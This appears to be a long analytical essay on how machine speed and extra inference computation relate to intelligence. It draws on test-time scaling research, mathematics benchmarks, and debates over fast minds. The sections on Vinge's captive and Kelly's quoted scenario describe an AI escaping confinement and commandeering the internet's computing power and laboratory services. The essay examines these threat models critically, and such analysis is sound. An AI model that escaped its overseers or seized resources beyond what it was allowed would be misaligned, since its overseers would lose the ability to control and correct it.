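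Intelligence tests also capture little of the benefit of speed. In a four-minute test, a mind running a thousand times faster would have the equivalent of nearly three days to think. It would finish every question but could still get some wrong because it never noticed the underlying rule. On an untimed test, its speed might not raise its score at all. But neither test includes the kind of work where speed helped most in the earlier cases, such as calculating thousands of trajectories or producing a forecast by a deadline.

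A quick person also differs from an ordinary person sped up. Quick people may have better connections or steadier attention, and if their memories fade at the usual rate, they get more done before forgetting. In thought experiments about accelerated minds, everything speeds up together, including forgetting. In the example of the partial result, a person sped up a thousandfold would take 2.4 milliseconds to complete the four steps, but the result would fade after two milliseconds. They would still fail, though they could try again a thousand times as often.

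## Language models given more computation per problem

A language model, unlike a person's brain, is easy to run at two speeds. It writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. If a machine takes 100 seconds to write a 10,000-token answer, a machine ten times faster can write the same answer in ten seconds. The model can also use the full 100 seconds to write 100,000 tokens, most of them working notes, and may reach a better answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this second use of speed, in which a model that produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time.

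Only the second use increases inference compute, the computation a trained model performs to produce an answer. People can also increase it on an ordinary machine by waiting longer or paying for more chips. As in the chess matches, the extra time substitutes for a faster machine.

### Ways to spend the computation

The simplest way to give a language model more computation per problem is to have it reason at greater length. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at arithmetic when prompted to write out intermediate steps. In 2024 Snell and colleagues reported that a small model could beat a larger one on some hard problems if it used its inference compute well. That year OpenAI also announced a model trained to reason at length before answering. Most leading models now work this way, and many let the user choose how much they reason.

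A model that follows a single chain of reasoning can make an early mistake, which it then has to find itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to encourage such checking, called budget forcing. When the model s1-32B is about to stop reasoning, the surrounding program blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then keeps reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests go up.

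Another way to use more computation is to make many separate attempts and choose among the results. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish this from a search that compares unfinished attempts, drops the weak ones and extends the promising ones, much as a chess program does with lines of play. They warn that these methods fail in different ways, so a result for one is weak evidence about another, even when both use the same amount of computation.

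A model can also work for longer with tools. For example, it can run a program, read the error message, change the program and run it again. Each round can give the model information it could not get by reasoning alone. But a faster model doesn't make the tools run faster, so by Amdahl's law it may finish the whole job only a little sooner.

Each token in a long chain of reasoning depends on the ones before it, so producing the chain quickly requires fast computation. Separate attempts at a problem can run in parallel, with a hundred machines making a hundred attempts at once, so they require only throughput.

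### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
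|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using a hundred times the computation to make 100 independent attempts at a problem raises a model's chance of solving it at least once from 1% to about 63%, or from 0.01% to about 1%. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the probabilities of success on difficult test problems can be extremely small, which makes them hard to estimate.

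You can't tell from an average score which row of the table applies. A model that scores 10% may have a 10% chance of solving each problem, in which case ten attempts at each will solve about 65% of them. Or it may always solve the same tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts will still solve only 10%. Real models fall somewhere in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight different ones. If the model had been equally likely to solve every problem, the two runs together should have solved about eleven.

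Training can also raise a model's score on one attempt while lowering its score over many attempts, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems will almost certainly solve all ten within 256 attempts at each. If after training it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its score on one attempt rises from 5% to 60%, but its score over 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

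### Recognising a right answer

A right answer among a hundred attempts is of little use if nobody can identify it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap, which only a perfect checker closes, as the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, minus the share for which the system picks a right one.

A common substitute for a checker is a vote, in which the system returns its most frequent answer. This works if the right answer is the most common one. If 1% of attempts are right and 30% make the same mistake, the system will nearly always return the mistake, and more attempts make that more likely.

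An imperfect checker has a similar problem when right answers are rare. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose a model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly makes 10,000 attempts. About 100 are right, and the checker accepts 90 of them, but it also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 31% of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't raise that share. The same checker does little harm on easy questions. In the simulation, a small model answered 97.3% of primary-school arithmetic problems correctly with an average of three attempts each, compared with 99% with a perfect checker.

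The checker is often another model that scores each answer. Hariri and colleagues point out that performance can then fall as the number of attempts rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in web search, coding, reasoning and the use of other tools to measure the gap between producing a successful attempt and selecting it. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half. When the models chose among their own attempts, their success rate was below that share with every method tested, and in some cases their choices got worse as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did not help. The team suspects that models judge their own work better because its style is familiar to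 them.

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well when they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, because a program can verify every step. The program checks only the Lean text, not any accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

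### Where the gains flatten or reverse

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has several settings for reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested it at five of these settings on an index combining several kinds of test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are programs that pass the model each problem and manage its notes.

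| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per index task | Puzzles, standard harness | Puzzles, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The first doubling of time adds nine points to the index score, and the last adds two. The curve resembles the one for Komodo's thinking time. But the index covers many kinds of task, so a rise from 43 to 57 is some gain in intelligence as defined here, which the faster chess program could not show.

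On the puzzles, changing the method helped more than raising the effort setting. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored higher with this second harness at no effort than with the standard one at maximum effort. Oddly, under the standard harness, low effort did worse than none. Higher effort also didn't always mean more total computation. The run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and the one at medium effort cost $48,090, perhaps because better moves finished the puzzles sooner.

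Letting a model work longer with tools can stop improving its results. Li and colleagues forced models to keep going by replacing each attempt to finish with an instruction to continue. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved by smaller and smaller amounts as the record of its work grew from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens. At 128,000, the team could no longer detect any improvement. Other models' scores fluctuated or fell from the start, and models failed some tasks with a longer record that they had solved with a shorter one. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, but they still levelled off. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may keep improving for longer.

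Extra reasoning can make models less accurate on easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

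The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team asked R1 each question five times without setting a length, and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong, and the drop did not appear when the team asked for particular lengths. The result for Opus 4 appeared with and without set lengths. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not hurt any model's performance.

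### The Erdős problems

Most reports of AI solving open mathematics problems leave out the failures and the cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that records both. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from those still open in August 2026. The test presents them as 68 statements in Lean. A model has to prove or disprove each statement without human help, and a program checks the result. The model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

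GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to its set-up. The totals below include the original run and come from the full paper, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution | Working time |
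|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none | none |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup> as one likes if *n* is large enough.

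Each model had the same $300 budget, so the comparison is evidence about the models rather than about spending. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so Sol could take roughly twice as many steps, yet it solved nothing. Astra solved only two problems, but it solved both every time it tried, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its success. Bad luck is harder to rule out for the other models, since a model with a 30% chance of solving each of those two problems would fail both about half the time.

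The further attempts used the same model, so they help show the effect of the budget, though less clearly because the set-up also varied. They solved three more problems, each at more than $300. Solving all five cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run by Epoch AI's estimate. The original run probably cost closer to $37,000, because Astra's prices were not yet public and Epoch AI used Sol's prices instead. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Even using the higher figure for the original run, solving two and a half times as many problems took about six times as much money.

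The 172 failures do not show that Astra could not solve the other 56 problems. If each attempt had had a 1% chance of success, there would still have been an 18% chance that all 172 failed. A hundred attempts at a single problem would distinguish a 1% chance from no chance fairly well, but at $300 each they would cost $30,000.

A faster machine would not have raised Astra's score unless it had also made tokens cheaper. The failed attempts in the original run ended because they reached the spending limit, not because they ran out of time. If the machine had been ten times faster at the same price per token, the two proofs would have taken about an hour and a half each instead of 15 and 16 hours, and the score would still have been two.

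A newer model helped more than the extra spending did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, produced by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, and that the average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that nearly all of the solutions needed only one prompt.

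The three-hour average is shorter than the time Astra took for any of its solutions, but the figures are not directly comparable. The average covers problems of very different difficulty and excludes failures, which OpenAI has not described, while Astra's times include writing the proof in Lean. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts that had none.

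A test by First Proof (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI on research mathematics, separates the effect of budget from that of the model more clearly. In October, First Proof gave several systems the same ten problems and had experts grade the answers. Astra on its own answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls Astra many times and checks its work, answered nine correctly for $1,888, about fifty-two times as much. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and answered none correctly. Ten problems are too few for precise comparisons, but the difference between nine and none at about the same cost is hard to attribute to chance.

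### Training a model to use extra steps

Models need training to benefit from long reasoning, and developers usually use reinforcement learning for this. The model attempts problems with known answers, writing many chains of reasoning for each. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. Checking a result or abandoning a hopeless approach tends to lead to right answers, so over many rounds the model does these things more often.

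*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) compared models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's scores collapsed as its reasoning got longer, while those of a model trained in the standard way fluctuated with no clear benefit. A third model, which the researchers had also rewarded for the quality of its reasoning steps, improved steadily to 76.5%. When they penalised needless reasoning as well, it reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens. Using a machine ten times faster to reason for longer would therefore have harmed the first model and helped the third up to a point. The budget-forcing result also depended on prior training, since s1-32B had learned from worked examples of reasoning before researchers made it reason for longer.

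How much speed helps thus depends partly on the method, as it did for chess programs with better pruning. Measurements of how much extra computation helps today's models may not hold for next year's, because training may change.

### Whether enough computation would make any model intelligent

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so nearly every text has some chance of appearing, however small. In principle, then, *p* is never quite zero, and any model with enough attempts and a perfect checker will solve any problem that has a solution short enough to write down, as will a program that types at random.

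Making more attempts per second helps little when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and only one exact text is correct. A program that picks each token at random from 100,000 possibilities has one chance in 10<sup>5000</sup>. A model that picks the right next token nine times in ten has about one chance in 6 × 10<sup>45</sup>. At a billion attempts a second it would need more than 10<sup>29</sup> years, and on a machine a thousand times faster it would still need more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If the model is right 99 times in 100, its chance is one in 23,000, and someone with a modest budget could have the proof within a week. Real problems are easier than this, because many different texts prove the same thing and a model can correct its own mistakes. Still, a moderate improvement in the model can be worth more than any increase in speed that engineers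 could plausibly achieve.

The argument also assumes a perfect checker, which exists for Lean proofs but little else. Nobody has one for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, where the only sure test may be to act on it and see what happens.

The case that more computation amounts to greater intelligence is stronger when people use the computation for training, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Training produces a different model, with a higher *p* on the next problem. But the extra computation helps only if the training procedure works, and the audio models showed that a model can use the same extra time quite differently depending on how it was trained.

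## A human mind and a dog's mind run thousands of times faster

Nobody has ever sped up a whole mind, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined doing it to a human's and a dog's. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) argued that machines more intelligent than people would probably exist within thirty years and might escape human control. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely, but Vinge thought confinement could not work.

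### The captive and the dog

Vinge imagined a person locked at home who can exchange only limited data with captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would almost certainly find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. He called a mind that is human in everything but speed "weak superhumanity".

If a guard takes one minute to read a message and reply, the captive has almost two years to prepare the next one. Five years of planning take about two and a half minutes of the guards' time. The argument assumes that an ordinary person could find a way out, given enough time. Real prisoners have decades to think and most stay inside, though their guards, unlike the captive's, think as fast as they do and can notice a half-dug tunnel. If the house had no data connection, a thousand years of thought would not get the captive out. The guards can also do their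 slow thinking before they lock anybody in. The captive's speed helps most if the guards have overlooked something or have to respond to him as he acts.

Vinge contrasted this with "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock. To show why the difference matters, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. At the captive's speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours. He left the question unanswered but clearly expected the answer to be no.

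The speed-up makes the captive dangerous because he can already make plans, use language and guess what a guard will believe. Extra time gives him more plans and better guesses. The dog, at the same speed, still has only a dog's abilities and no plans that extra time could improve. Whether a fast machine would be dangerous therefore depends on what it could do at ordinary speed, and we cannot learn that about a real machine from either thought experiment.

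Even a human mind might eventually run out of new thoughts. Vinge wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, three thousand years pass in about 26 hours. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years of thinking. The two estimates don't quite agree, but either would leave the captive far more time than it needs.

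### Walsh's dog and its critics

The computer scientist Toby Walsh used the example of a dog to argue against the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will start to improve itself and quickly surpass ours. Some people expect this partly because silicon is so much faster than brain cells. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) replied that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. A later version of the argument in Scroll.in adds that the dog could not talk to you or compose a sonnet.

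Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. He granted that faster computers would help, because programs could learn more quickly and from more data, but he argued that a higher clock speed would not be enough by itself. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and he doubted that speed could replace them.

That doubt is reasonable for some kinds of experience but not for others. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself in hours, because a faster machine also produced the games faster. A machine that has to learn how children grow up or how a bridge ages cannot speed up its experience in the same way.

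The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) collects several replies to Walsh. One is that people may eventually build a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Speeding up an emulation would produce a fast human mind, like Vinge's captive, rather than a fast dog's mind. Another is that a machine might develop such powerful ways of representing what it knows that it soon thinks better than people do. Under both replies, Walsh is right about dogs, but the machine would not resemble one. But nobody has emulated a human brain, so the first reply only shows that a fast human-like mind may be possible.

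The dog argument also assumes that the dog's mind never changes. Dogs and people share an ancestor that lived roughly 90 million years ago and was presumably no better at chess than a dog. Through natural selection, some of its descendants became able to play chess. If somebody could run populations of animals and their surroundings a million times faster, the same history would take about 90 years. Nobody knows how to do this, and the outcome might be different, but the extra speed would be used to search for a new method instead of repeating an old one.

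### Twenty-seven years in a day

The strongest argument that fast minds could be dangerous assumes only human-level intelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds*, a blog post by Milan (2024), reproduces Bostrom's description of a brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain. The emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If it ran a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

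Bostrom also imagined a friend dropping a teacup. He suggested that at 10,000 times human speed, you could watch the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours, and have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. His estimate was a little long, since a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter. If you ordered the replacement from a website that responds in a fifth of a second, you would seem to wait over half an hour for each page.

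Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reach the same factor of 10,000 from hardware. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, they start from the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest brain cells fire only about a hundred times. One billion divided by a hundred is ten million. They then allow a thousand transistor switches, one after another, to do the work of a single firing. This leaves

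10<sup>9</sup> / (10<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup>) = 10<sup>4</sup>,

or 10,000 times human speed.

| Speed compared with a person | One second outside corresponds to | One day outside corresponds to | Five years of thinking take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 seconds | 10 days | 6 months |
| 100 times | 1 minute 40 seconds | 100 days | 18 days |
| 10,000 times | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 4.4 hours |
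| 1,000,000 times | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 2.6 minutes |

Some achievements consist almost entirely of thinking. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly alone, before announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. At 10,000 times his speed, a mind with the same mathematical ability could do that work in just over six hours and finish several such projects in a day.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine would not need to eat or sleep, and that it could copy itself and share experiences between the copies. They argue that a large advantage on even one or two dimensions might be decisive, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who dominated others without having different brains. The conquistadors also had many local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents, so their success is poor evidence about thinking, although it does show that a group can lose to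 people who are no more intelligent.

### From the speed of parts to the speed of thought

Yudkowsky and Soares use the 10,000 to illustrate what physics permits, not to make a prediction about any machine. Their allowance covers the information that a firing passes on, whose strength might have to change a thousand times along the way, but not the computation for determining whether a cell should fire. They know of no agreement on how much computation that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row.

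The speed-up depends heavily on how many switches in a row each firing takes. Doubling that number from 1,000 to 2,000 would halve the speed-up to 5,000. If each firing took 100,000 switches, the machine would think 100 times as fast as a person, and if it took ten million, the machine would be no faster than a person.

We can infer little about intelligence from the speed of components alone, as an older comparison shows. John von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, noted that a signal passes from one neuron to the next in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the receiving neuron can't respond normally again until about 15 milliseconds after the first signal. He thought this longer time, which includes recovery, was the better measure of a neuron's speed. Vacuum tubes and transistors needed a microsecond or less, including recovery, so they were 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast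 as neurons.

So the parts of a 1950s computer already had the full 10,000-fold speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares later allowed for machine thought. Those computers still did not think 10,000 times faster than people, because nobody had a program that did what a human mind does, and the computers had far too few parts to run one.

Von Neumann also compared neurons and vacuum tubes by size and power. Estimates in his day put some ten billion neurons in a brain of about a litre that ran on about 10 watts, while a single vacuum tube used 5 to 10 watts. (Modern estimates for the brain are about 86 billion neurons and 20 watts.) For the same volume or power, a brain had 100 million to a billion times as many parts as a computer. The computer's parts were at least 10,000 times faster, but he concluded that a brain could still do about 10,000 times as many operations as a computer of the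 same size in the same time.

He warned against simply trading speed for more parts, or more parts for speed. Extra parts do not help when each step depends on the last. A machine that does a brain's parallel work one step at a time needs more memory, because it has to store every intermediate result until it is needed.

Modern hardware has closed much of the gap in throughput. Dennett cited an estimate that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a mind 10,000 times faster would need 10<sup>19</sup>, roughly the capacity of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies have bought in very large numbers. Getting so many chips to work as one brain would be harder. If a neuron fires a hundred times a second, the machine has one microsecond to do everything that happens between two firings. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, and data moves between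 chips more slowly than light. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny or by living in a virtual one. A small machine would also have shorter internal delays.

Ten thousand times human speed is therefore a defensible guess about what engineers could eventually build once somebody finds the right program, but it is not a measurement.

### How fast AI works in 2026

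Today's language models do not emulate brains, but we can compare how fast they and people produce words. Commercial models commonly write around 100 tokens a second, or about 75 English words. A person speaks two or three words a second and types less than one. By this rough measure, a model is about 30 times as fast as a speaker and 100 times as fast as a typist.

The ratio is larger for reading. Most people take about seven hours to read a 100,000-word book, while a model with a large enough context window can process it in under a minute, at least 400 times as fast. But the model processes many of the words in parallel, so much of this advantage is throughput.

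The time a model and a person each take to finish the same task is a better comparison than these ratios, none of which measures the speed of thought. A model may write thousands of tokens of working notes on a puzzle that a person solves at a glance, but it may also write a page of sound argument much faster than a person could. The comparison works only if the model can do the task.

The economist Mert Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published by MIT's business school in September 2026, that he had heard from software developers that they could now do in minutes what used to take an entire day. If an eight-hour job now takes ten minutes, it is done 48 times faster, and if it takes half an hour, 16 times faster. These are reports from users, who may remember their successes best. The hardest problems often have no human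 time for comparison. GPT-6 Astra needed between 5 and 84 hours for each of its solutions to the Erdős problems described earlier, but no person had solved those problems in decades of trying.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar range in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The powerful AI he expects would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow it down. That is 100 to 1,000 times slower than the mind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. At ten times human speed, Vinge's captive would need six months of outside time for five years of planning, and an attentive guard might well catch him in that time.

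Amodei also expects the computers used to train such a model to be able to run millions of copies. A million copies at ten times human speed could do as much work in a day as ten million people, if the work divides into independent parts. But they could not finish seven years of dependent steps in an afternoon. This limit matters a great deal for a proof in which each idea depends on the last, and hardly at all for a plan with many separate targets.

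### Thinkism

The writer Kevin Kelly objects that even an extremely fast thinker would change the world slowly. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he uses the title word for the belief that thinking hard enough can solve any problem. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours and works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks "not much" would really happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

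He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the necessary facts. Researchers have to run experiments on living things. These experiments take days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but somebody still has to check the simulation against a real cell, which lives at its usual pace.

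This is Amdahl's law applied to science. Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with six years of thinking and writing and four of trials. A mind 10,000 times faster reduces the six years to about five hours, but the trials still take four years, so the whole project is only about 2.5 times faster.

Researchers may also have to wait for physical resources. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to additional capital, such as machines and buildings, and only about a tenth to private research. Much of that tenth may depend on equipment and laboratories as well as researchers.

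Protein structure provides some evidence for each side. Laboratories used to spend months or years working out the shape of each protein, and DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many natural proteins in minutes. Kelly would have been wrong to expect every such question to need a new experiment. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that people had spent decades measuring.

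Kelly allows that AI would speed up science, perhaps considerably, but denies that it would produce results at once. A fast thinker could also need fewer experiments, by choosing each one better and learning more from the results. That would shorten the four years in the example, though by how much depends on the problem.

### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a useful test because programmers work with text and don't have to wait for cells to grow. Even in software, the gains shrink before they reach the user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who had begun using AI tools with developers from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous twelve weeks.

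The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task by themselves. The table gives the estimated output of a developer who has adopted all three, compared with one who has adopted none.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
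| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. These figures slightly overstate the gap, because autonomous agents cannot release software directly and, as Eastwood notes, the team did not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

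Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In a simplified version of their model, let *A* be the amount of code arriving at a stage and *H* the human effort there, both starting at 1 and counting equally. The stage then produces

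(½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If *A* doubles while *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. A second stage of the same kind reduces that 26% gain to 10%. People can avoid these limits by moving effort from writing to reviewing, or by letting machines review too, and the paper allows for some automation of later stages.

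The team also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but their total use in their first three months had not grown. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find and adopt them, and the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The study matched developers rather than randomising them, so those who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that the matching missed. It also excludes most software that companies write for their own use. More importantly, later generations of the tools also work by better methods, so comparing them is not the same as comparing one mind at two speeds. The results are good evidence that making one stage of a job much more productive can have a small effect on the whole, but weaker evidence about a system that does every stage itself or has no reason to wait for a reviewer.

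### The slow corporation

Most experiments in AI research also run on computers, but researchers have to share a limited supply of chips. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if researchers were slower, in order to challenge the idea that this limit would keep faster researchers from achieving much.

They imagine three companies with the same total computation but very different amounts of time for their people to use it.

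| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading company | Today's mixture | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

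AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose researchers are AIs that think fifty times faster than people. It would have one year and 10 million chips, but to its staff the year would feel like fifty and the chips would seem fifty times slower.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly. Its staff have only a week to think of experiments, run them and learn from the results, and half a billion chips can't make up for that. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much speed and staff slows progress so much, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. He expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times.

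The guess supports much of Kelly's argument. Researchers who are fifty times as fast, fifty times as numerous and better at their jobs would produce only twenty times the progress. The fiftyfold speed also includes a factor of three for working day and night and something for better coordination, so the thinking itself would be at most about 17 times as fast as a person's, well within Amodei's range.

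Greenblatt and Lifland discuss why losing a resource might matter more than gaining more of it. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water adds little because the amount of land stays the same. They doubt that AI research has reached such a limit. The computation available to it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and researchers made use of the increase. They also imagine aliens fifty times slower than us. Our companies would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could have argued just as confidently that more speed would not help.

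A commenter on the post replied that progress may depend on experiments with the largest models, and that researchers have not been able to run many more of these. Researchers could not have learned how to train a model to reason from any number of experiments on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not learn to reason. The response under the post was that fast researchers could improve their methods by running many experiments on a smaller model. They would start about four years behind but might soon catch up.

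SlowCorp may also do badly for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. Its staff learned their habits in a world where projects last months and a week is barely enough time to get started. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes the slow case somewhat harsher. The comparison cannot establish a factor of twenty, or any other figure. But anyone who thinks that slower researchers would achieve much less, while faster ones would achieve no more, would have to explain why human speed happens to be just enough.

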